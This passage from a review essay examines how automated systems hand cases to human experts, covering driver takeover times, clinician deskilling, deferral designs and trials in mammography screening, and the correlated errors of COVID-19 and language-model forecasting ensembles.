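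### The time drivers need

A driver who takes over from an automated car has limited time to respond, unlike a radiologist, who can usually take as long as a case requires. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or if the request to take over was only visual. They responded faster if the situation was urgent or if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

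The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take control when they were under no time pressure. Part of that range reflects drivers who chose not to hurry, but it suggests that some people want far more time than an emergency would allow. Drivers who have grabbed the wheel may also still not understand why they needed to take over.

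### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators with the tasks designers don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. Operators must also take over when the automation fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when taking over. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

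*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of such a loss in medicine. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still performed some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

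The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier unaided examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent of the later ones (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. Finding advanced adenomas matters more for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

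The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the later patients were younger on average, although more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Zhou's commentary (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. It was also unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The result may not apply elsewhere, because the study included only 19 doctors and the detection rate was low from the start.

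Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy videos when a detection system was running. Doctors who got used to searching less with AI might also have searched less without it.

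Either explanation would matter for human fallback. In a review of 44 trials, which Zhou summarises, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without, so AI seems to help while it works. But a hospital that switched it off after a shift might get worse results than before it bought the system. It also becomes harder to compare AI fairly with a person working alone. If doctors in a trial's unaided group have been using AI on other days, their results may understate how well they would have done if they had never used it.

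### Hiding the AI's answer

One way to limit automation bias is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Kunar tested this on students with no medical training, who searched for cancer in mammograms, a tenth of which contained it. The computer's marks were in the right place for 60 per cent of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 per cent and absent for the rest. Students missed fewer cancers when they always searched before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared immediately, with no increase in false alarms.

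Making the marks optional was less useful, because the students asked for them in only 34 per cent of trials. Searching first may also have a drawback, because Kunar cites an eye-movement study in which people searched less of the image if they knew that the computer's marks would follow. A deferral system can avoid this by never showing its answer on the cases it hands over, though the person then loses any useful information in that answer.

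### Inserting test cases

Airports in many countries project false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to train and monitor staff. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets like these also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among letters resembling an L, and a T was present in a tenth of the 250 searches. Adding 50 searches with feedback, either in one block or spread throughout, led the students to find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

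A second experiment came closer to testing a new kind of case, by having 160 students look for both a T and an O. When all the inserted targets were the same letter, the students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Inserted test cases may therefore keep a reviewer alert to known failures, but they are unlikely to help with a new kind of failure that nobody has thought to insert. They might even draw attention away from it, since eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the targets inserted most often.

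It may also be hard to insert enough test cases. When all 50 inserted searches contained a target, they raised the share of searches with targets from 10 to 25 per cent. To reach 25 per cent in breast screening, where about 0.3 per cent of women have cancer, a clinic would have to add one test case for every three real patients. Evans and colleagues inserted far fewer cases, which revealed a 30 per cent miss rate but did not prevent it. Inserted cases may be more practical for measuring a reviewer's performance than for improving it.

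### Practice

Bainbridge suggested regular manual work or simulator training to preserve skills. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover responded faster, which gives some support to practice, at least in the short term. In the Polish study, doctors still performed 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47 per cent) without the AI after it arrived, but their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If the AI caused the fall, doing nearly half of the examinations without it was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback might work better, but the study did not test it.

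### Deferral that follows the expert

A system could also adjust to changes in the person. In one study of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite this result in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* as a reason to drop the assumption, standard in learning to defer, that an expert's accuracy is fixed. Their system still defers when the expert is more likely than the model to be right, but it updates its estimate of the expert's accuracy over time.

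A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, makes this estimate from the current input and a record of whether the expert was right on earlier deferred cases. When the expert seems to be tiring, the system defers fewer cases.

Mou and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people who had labelled the pictures. Joint accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with standard deferral. They then replayed the three people's actual answers and found gains of 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. The method also did better on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. Nobody has tested the system with people who receive its deferred cases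 as they work.

Most of the gain came from training the system on the usual pattern of fatigue. When the expert followed that pattern, withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the CIFAR-10 score by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. However, the system receives feedback only on the cases it defers, so if it has almost stopped deferring, it may not detect that the expert has recovered.

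The method also assumes that only the expert changes and the task stays the same. Suppose a new scanner makes both the doctor and the model less accurate. The doctor's recent mistakes would lower the system's estimate of the doctor's accuracy, but the model's confidence might not fall. The system could then keep more cases for the model even though the model had become less reliable.

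## Clinical studies of sharing cases between AI and doctors

Breast cancer screening provides the most clinical evidence on how to divide cases between a model and people. Screening programmes examine very large numbers of women, nearly all of them healthy, and follow-up usually shows who had cancer. Several countries already have two radiologists read each mammogram, which is in effect a human ensemble.

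### Double reading

In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report that of every 1,000 women in their study, 118 had their scans discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled and 6 had cancer. In Britain, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may settle disagreements. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads alone.

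Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or system finds, and specificity is the share of healthy women it clears. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They matter because the screening missed some of them.

The second reader adds a good deal. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) reports German data in which the average reader found about 87 per cent of the cancers that the pair found between them. This implies that about 74 per cent of those cancers were found by both readers and about a quarter by only one.

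### Decision referral

Leibig and colleagues proposed decision referral, a form of deferral with two thresholds. The AI gives each scan a score between 0 and 1. It classifies scans below the lower threshold as normal and scans above the upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the cases in between without seeing the AI's output.

They simulated this arrangement on past scans from the German screening programme. They trained the model and set the thresholds on data from six sites, then tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two other sites. The table shows the results at those two sites, weighted to match ordinary screening.

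| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans the AI correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, more caution | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist overall, but better on the scans where it was confident. In the main setting, the joint system therefore did better than either alone, unlike the average human-AI combination in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The joint system also helped at new hospitals with the thresholds unchanged, raising sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 at the original sites.

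But this was a mild shift, because all eight sites belonged to one national programme. Sensitivity was also consistent across scanners from three manufacturers. However, Leibig and colleagues split their data by site and patient, not by manufacturer, so they did not test the model on an unfamiliar make of scanner.

The study also used a single radiologist as its baseline, although two normally read each scan. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the pair's sensitivity was 100 per cent by definition, and the study could not test whether the AI would have caught cancers that both readers missed. Vara, a company that sells screening software, funded the study and employed most of its authors.

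Like most simulations of deferral, this one used decisions radiologists had made in ordinary work, and assumed they would judge the referred scans the same way after the AI had removed the rest. Radiologists may behave differently if the share of scans with cancer changes, but Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among the referred scans as in the whole population. It is less certain how radiologists would respond to a stream of scans that are all hard to classify.

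### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI and when to defer to a clinician. For each training case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer. It does not need access to the AI's inner workings, so a hospital can add CoDoC to a commercial product it cannot modify.

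CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each AI score. As in learning to defer, it then defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better, given the weights the developer chooses for missed cancers and false alarms. It smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores because many different thresholds may fit a small set of cases equally well. With fewer than about 1,000 training cases, smoothing did better than a direct search for thresholds like that of Leibig and colleagues, but the two methods gave nearly identical results with large training sets.

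The main test used scans of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. It counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those the original readers missed, so its sensitivities are lower than those in the German study. In the table, both versions of CoDoC use settings that favour specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
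| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC deferred to two readers, it matched their sensitivity, raised fewer false alarms and reduced their work by two-thirds. This is a fairer comparison than the one with a single radiologist. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the version that defers to one reader as more accurate than double reading. But its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers in the test. Its higher specificity does not obviously make up for that.

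Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening, using chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka and five commercial AI systems, none of which had been trained on data from the three screening centres there. CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity. Deferral did not improve the other two, which were much better than the radiologists. They then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by fitting a very flexible rule to the test cases themselves. These two systems still gained almost nothing, so no rule based on their scores could have made deferring to the radiologists useful.

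### Separate measures of uncertainty

Both of these designs use the AI's score as its measure of confidence. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that added a separate estimate of uncertainty. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the AI's average score for the most suspicious region. When uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

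The AI was certain about 38 per cent of the scans. For every 1,000 women screened, the simulated system recalled 23.6 and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for double reading. The AI ranked a scan with cancer above one without it 96 per cent of the time when it was certain and 87 per cent when it was not, so the certainty measure identified scans that the AI read less accurately. But Verboom told AuntMinnieEurope, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the scans the AI was uncertain about. All the scans came from one screening unit, so the study does not show whether the measure would still identify the AI's less accurate readings after a change of scanner or population.

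A smaller study, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion* (2024), imitated an ensemble by running one network repeatedly with random layers skipped. At the same specificity as radiologists, the network found 92 per cent of all cancerous regions and 97 per cent among the half it was most certain about. Variation between the runs and the entropy of their average identified that half about equally well. Similarly, on image benchmarks, disagreement added little information beyond ordinary uncertainty measures.

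### New hospitals and scanners

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC under a larger shift by applying their mammography AI to scans from an American community centre whose data had not been used to train the model. The AI became clearly less accurate. CoDoC still improved on the radiologists' sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2) at similar specificity, or on their specificity by 3.2 points at similar sensitivity. It also more than halved the number of readings they had to do. It achieved this by deferring to radiologists on more of the cases where the AI had become unreliable.

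This required local data, because Dvijotham and colleagues kept the same AI but fitted a new deferral rule to 8,783 scans from the centre, including 139 with cancer. They report that as few as 40 local cases were enough. They presumably mean 40 cancers, because 40 ordinary scans there would usually include no more than one. To adjust the rule, a screening clinic could need thousands of scans and time for diagnoses to emerge. The radiologists also had three-dimensional images, which would have helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

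Shifts can also occur within a familiar population. Among British women over 70, the AI raised significantly more false alarms than the first reader. CoDoC was not given the women's ages, but it deferred more of their scans. It recovered only part of the lost specificity and still did worse than the reader.

Researchers have also used ensembles to choose which patients to refer. *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI* (2020), an early example, used ensembles of ten models to select uncertain negative results on eye scans for a person to check. Images from outside the training data received higher uncertainty scores, which such a system needs in order to flag them.

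*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of ensembles under shift. It used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. About 14 doctors had judged each case. The tests covered patients from hospitals included in training, patients from two excluded hospitals, and patients scanned with 15 excluded ultrasound devices. The AI referred patients to doctors when its predictions were least certain.

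The table shows results from the paper's supplement, *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. The F1 score combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer diagnoses that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The joint score is calculated over all coverage levels from 50 to 100 per cent and has a maximum of 0.5.

| | One network, F1 | Ensemble, F1 | One network with doctors, joint score | Ensemble with doctors, joint score |
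|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospitals | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.394 | 0.390 |
| New hospitals | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| New devices | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.390 | 0.389 |

The ensemble helped only at the new hospitals, because it made fewer errors there than the single network. It was no better at choosing which patients to refer. It ranked a randomly chosen error as less certain than a randomly chosen correct answer 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the single network. This fits the finding by Abe and colleagues that ensembles are better models but have no special ability to detect a shift.

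Referring cases to doctors mattered more than whether the system used one network or several. At the new hospitals and on the new devices, the AI alone no longer had an advantage over doctors, but the joint systems did better than either alone. On the new devices, the joint systems raised the F1 score by about 4 per cent while using a quarter of the doctors' time. The best systems referred more patients after a shift than before it.

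These figures are probably optimistic, because Konuk and colleagues chose each method's best measure of certainty after seeing the test results. They warn that a referral threshold set on familiar patients may not suit unfamiliar ones. A hospital that kept the old threshold might refer too few patients to doctors, or too many, since accuracy fell once referrals passed a certain point.

### The MASAI trial

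A trial can include effects that simulations leave out, such as automation bias and changes in how carefully radiologists look. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), the women attended four sites in southwest Sweden.

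The AI assessed each scan's risk, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it, and helped them find cancers. At least one radiologist read every scan, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* confirms. The AI therefore decided no case alone, so in the terms used for deferral, its coverage was zero. Such a system can save at most half of the readings, and MASAI's saved 44 per cent.

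Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. It did so, with a ratio between the groups of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, but this comparison was only descriptive.

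Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, and about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with this AI can replace two for most scans under familiar conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about new conditions. The trial took place in one country with one type of mammography device, and Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, reports that the trial covered one round of screening and that less experienced radiologists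 might get different results. A clinic that installs a later version or connects it to another make of scanner can't assume the same figures apply.

Another arrangement replaces one of the two radiologists with an AI, so the radiologist and the AI have one vote each. Eisemann and colleagues summarise a Swedish study of this design, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist and an AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women.

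### The PRAIM study

PRAIM tested a version of decision referral in routine German screening, using Vara's software. Eisemann and colleagues analysed the results of 461,818 women. A total of 119 radiologists read the women's scans at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

Radiologists made every decision here too. The software tagged scans that it classified as normal with high confidence, and radiologists could see the tag before they read the scan. It also had a "safety net" that showed a warning and marked the suspicious region if a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Hiding the warning until the radiologist has formed an opinion limits automation bias, but the visible "normal" tag may encourage it.

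After statistical adjustment, double reading with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. About 60 per cent of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. Results on interval cancers will need longer follow-up.

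This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used Vara's software to read the scans it had tagged normal, then switched to another program for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The study also counted a woman in the AI group if only one of her two readers had used the software, which was true of more than half the group.

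PRAIM also shows where the human and machine checks on each other were most productive. The table covers the group screened with AI.

| | Scans | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tagged normal, but radiologists sent to conference | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |
| Radiologist judged normal, but accepted the AI's warning | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |

Recalls prompted by the AI's warnings found one cancer for every 2.7 patients recalled, compared with one for every 95 when radiologists recalled patients whose scans the AI had tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues therefore simulated a system in which nobody reads the scans tagged normal, 57 per cent of the total. The detection rate was still 16.7 per cent higher than with double reading without AI, and the recall rate was 15 per cent lower.

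The simulation may undercount the cancers that such a system would miss, because radiologists spent less time on scans with the tag. Their median reading time was 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans with neither a tag nor a warning. The software also classified scans in the group without AI, but the radiologists could not see the results. They found one cancer for every 4,300 scans classified as normal, compared with one for every 7,700 when at least one reader used the software. Each figure is based on 25 cancers or fewer. Differences between the groups could explain the gap, but so could radiologists reading tagged scans less carefully.

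PRAIM included more variety than MASAI. The sites used scanners from five manufacturers, and Vara updated the software ten times during the study, including three updates to the AI models. The overall benefit therefore does not depend on one fixed product. But Eisemann and colleagues broke down their results by age, breast density and screening round, not by scanner or software version, so the average could hide a failure on one scanner or after one update.

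A clinic that stopped reading the scans tagged normal would also find such a failure harder to notice. It could have radiologists check a random sample, but missed cancers are so rare that the sample would have to be large. At the rates in PRAIM, a sample of 1,000 of these scans would usually contain no cancer that a radiologist could find. Even if an update made such misses ten times as common, the same sample would contain only one or two.

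## The record of forecasting ensembles in the COVID-19 pandemic

Unlike most of the clinical studies, which tested AI in familiar conditions, the COVID-19 pandemic tested an ensemble in conditions that kept changing. From April 2020, dozens of independent teams sent weekly predictions to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive run by a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. In those two years, because of new variants, policies and habits, similar recent case counts could be followed by very different numbers a month later, which is a form of concept shift.

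### How the Hub combined forecasts

The teams submitted ranges as well as single numbers. For deaths, each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. If a model's 97.5 per cent quantile for next week's deaths in a state is 400, the forecast probability of more than 400 deaths is 2.5 per cent. The 2.5 and 97.5 per cent quantiles are the ends of the model's 95 per cent interval.

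Each week, the Hub combined the models' forecasts one quantile at a time. At first it took the mean, but in July 2020 it switched to the median, which limits the effect of one extreme model. If five models have 97.5 per cent quantiles of 300, 320, 350, 400 and 2,000 deaths, the mean is 674 and the median is 350.

The median can also hide disagreement between models. Suppose three models have 95 per cent intervals of 90 to 110, 190 to 210 and 290 to 310 deaths. The median interval is 190 to 210, as narrow as each model's own, even though the three forecasts contradict each other. Averaging the models' probabilities would instead give an interval from about 90 to 310.

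### How researchers scored the forecasts

A good interval is narrow but still contains the outcome. The interval score therefore adds a penalty for missing the outcome to the interval's width. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome,

where the distance is zero if the outcome is inside. Lower scores are better. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of a 50 per cent interval from 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The width is 20 and the penalty is 4 × 10 = 40, so the score is 60. For a 95 per cent interval, the penalty would be 40 times the distance. The weighted interval score combines the scores of all a forecast's intervals with the error of its median.

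Researchers divide this score by a simple baseline's score, after adjusting for how hard each model's targets were to predict. The baseline predicts that the latest weekly number will continue, with a range based on past changes. Researchers also measure interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. A well-calibrated model's 95 per cent intervals contain about 95 per cent of outcomes. Interval coverage is different from the coverage of a system that hands over some cases to humans.

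### Deaths

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models, including the ensemble and the baseline, on their forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 states from April 2020 to October 2021. The models made these forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

| | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Median of the 26 teams' models | 0.89 | 78% |
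| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

The ensemble had the lowest error, but one team's model came within about 3 per cent of it and had slightly better interval coverage. The ensemble's advantage was that the CDC did not have to guess in advance which team would do best, and different models led in different phases of the pandemic. The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every location and the only one to rank in the top half of models on more than three-quarters of its predictions, but it made the single best prediction less often than any other model.

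The ensemble was less reliable when deaths changed quickly. Models generally predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained less than 80 per cent of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95 per cent but were very wide.

### Cases

Cases were harder to predict than deaths. Reported cases usually rise before deaths do, so death forecasters had an early warning, while case forecasters had no equally clear signal. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams and found that only seven models beat the baseline at state level.

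The 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than half of outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's intervals for the following week contained fewer than half. Forecasts also lagged behind turning points, most often predicting a clear increase when cases were already at their peak. The baseline always predicts no change, but it beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its wider intervals allowed for more uncertainty.

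The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. This was a kind of human fallback in which people withdrew the whole system instead of overriding individual forecasts. The true numbers arrived within weeks, which seldom happens with a medical classifier, so people could see that the prediction intervals were failing. Even so, the withdrawal came 13 months after the failures of November 2020. The last ensemble forecasts the CDC published had the worst scores of the period, and in most locations the reported numbers fell outside the 95 per cent interval at every horizon from one to four weeks.

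One team's ensemble, LNQ-ens1, did better than the Hub's. It combined three machine-learning models with weights that the team chose by hand each week, and its 95 per cent intervals contained at least 90 per cent of outcomes at national, state and county level. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record doesn't cover the Delta and Omicron waves. The Hub also tried weighting models by their past performance, but this did no better than the simple median.

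Influenza forecasts had similar problems. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) reports that the American ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained 86 per cent of outcomes one week ahead in the second season, but only 78 per cent four weeks ahead. While hospital admissions rose and peaked that winter, the only model whose intervals contained more than 80 per cent of outcomes was based on human judgement. This is some evidence in favour of human input, though the model did not qualify for the full-season comparison. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also found that models were generally overconfident, and that they could usefully forecast deaths further ahead than cases.

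### Why so many models failed together

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) argue in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* that the ensemble gained little over its best member because the models made similar errors. They found that errors in weekly case forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of models. At that correlation, 28 models provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. When they sorted the models into four clusters, the average correlation within clusters was 0.91, and many pairs exceeded 0.95. Most teams had used one of a few kinds of model and fitted it to the same reports of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

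Dudley and Eisenberg use the forecasts of deaths to illustrate how much correlated or biased errors limit an ensemble's accuracy. The ensemble's average absolute error was 34 per cent lower than the baseline's. They calculate that 28 models, each 5 per cent better than the baseline, would together have been 97 per cent better if their errors had been independent and unbiased. This figure is too high because they divided the error itself by 28. Averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28, and so the typical error by the square root of 28, or about 5.3. The improvement would therefore have been about 82 per cent.

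Correlation between the models can account for the large gap that remains after the correction. With a correlation of 0.60, the same 28 weak models would together be only 26 per cent better than the baseline. Models as good as the Hub's median model, which was 13 per cent better than the baseline, would together be 32 per cent better. That is close to the actual 34 per cent, but the match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the 34 per cent from forecasts of deaths.

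Some of the shared error came from a mechanism that many models left out. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people who can still catch the disease, but models that simply extend recent trends ignore this. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, added the mechanism by multiplying each forecast by

e^(−θ × running total of the forecasts),

where they estimate θ from the errors of past forecasts. Suppose a model predicts 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 cases in the next three weeks and θ is 0.0001. The running totals are 1,000, 3,000 and 7,000, so the adjusted forecasts are about 900, 1,480 and 1,990.

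This adjustment improved the Hub's ensemble by 5.2 per cent overall and by 10.0 per cent before and during peaks. The improvement suggests that many of the models overshot the peaks, because the median would already have removed most of the error if only a few had. But the adjustment can only lower a forecast, so it would not have helped the ensemble predict the start of the Omicron wave.

### Language models as forecasters

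Language models on a panel make many of the same errors when they judge text, and this seems to hold when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error on each question was its predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

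The contrast between models and people is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The range for people comes from earlier research on different questions, and Spiro's measure gives high correlations even for forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two people independently write down random probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's error, and the random guess contributes 0.04. Their errors share only the outcome, so the correlation between them is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. Averaging their guesses would help little, even though they share no mistaken beliefs. A fair comparison would require individual forecasts from both models and people on the same questions.

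Tests of newer models also found limited diversity. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The average member's Brier score was above 0.5, and averaging the forecasts improved on it by only 0.0047. Some of this agreement is a good sign, since every competent forecaster should favour the stronger team.

A less accurate model can still be useful in an ensemble if its errors differ from those of the other members, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions used two from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone,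 but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where constant answers of 50 per cent score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. However, they chose the combinations and scored them on the same questions, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

### Cause and hindsight

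The Hub's archive is strong evidence of how well the forecasts performed, because teams made them in real time and researchers scored them against the same outcomes. It is much weaker evidence of why some did better, because teams chose their own methods and data, changed their models, and joined or left at different times. Cramer and colleagues note that the Hub did not collect versions of a model with particular features removed, which would have shown what each feature contributed. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether LNQ-ens1 did well because of one of its component models, its data or its hand-chosen weights.

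The causes of the failures are also hard to establish. Interval coverage clearly fell during surges, but testing habits and reporting also changed during the pandemic, and nobody can observe the same winter without a new variant. Shared errors are a plausible explanation that fits the theory, but we cannot tell from the archive alone how much of the fall they caused. Forecasts may also change the outcomes they predict, for example if people stay at home because of an alarming one.

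Judging models only at turning points would also be misleading, because it would ignore false alarms. A model that predicted a surge every week would appear accurate at the start of each wave. Cramer and colleagues therefore recommend judging models over the whole period as well as at critical moments.

Researchers can test causes more directly by changing one part of a model and rerunning it on old data, as Gibson and colleagues did with the ensemble. But old data may contain information that forecasters did not have at the time. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve forecasting programs. In a retrospective test on COVID-19 hospital admissions from the 2024–25 season, the programs their system chose averaged a weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's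 ensemble.

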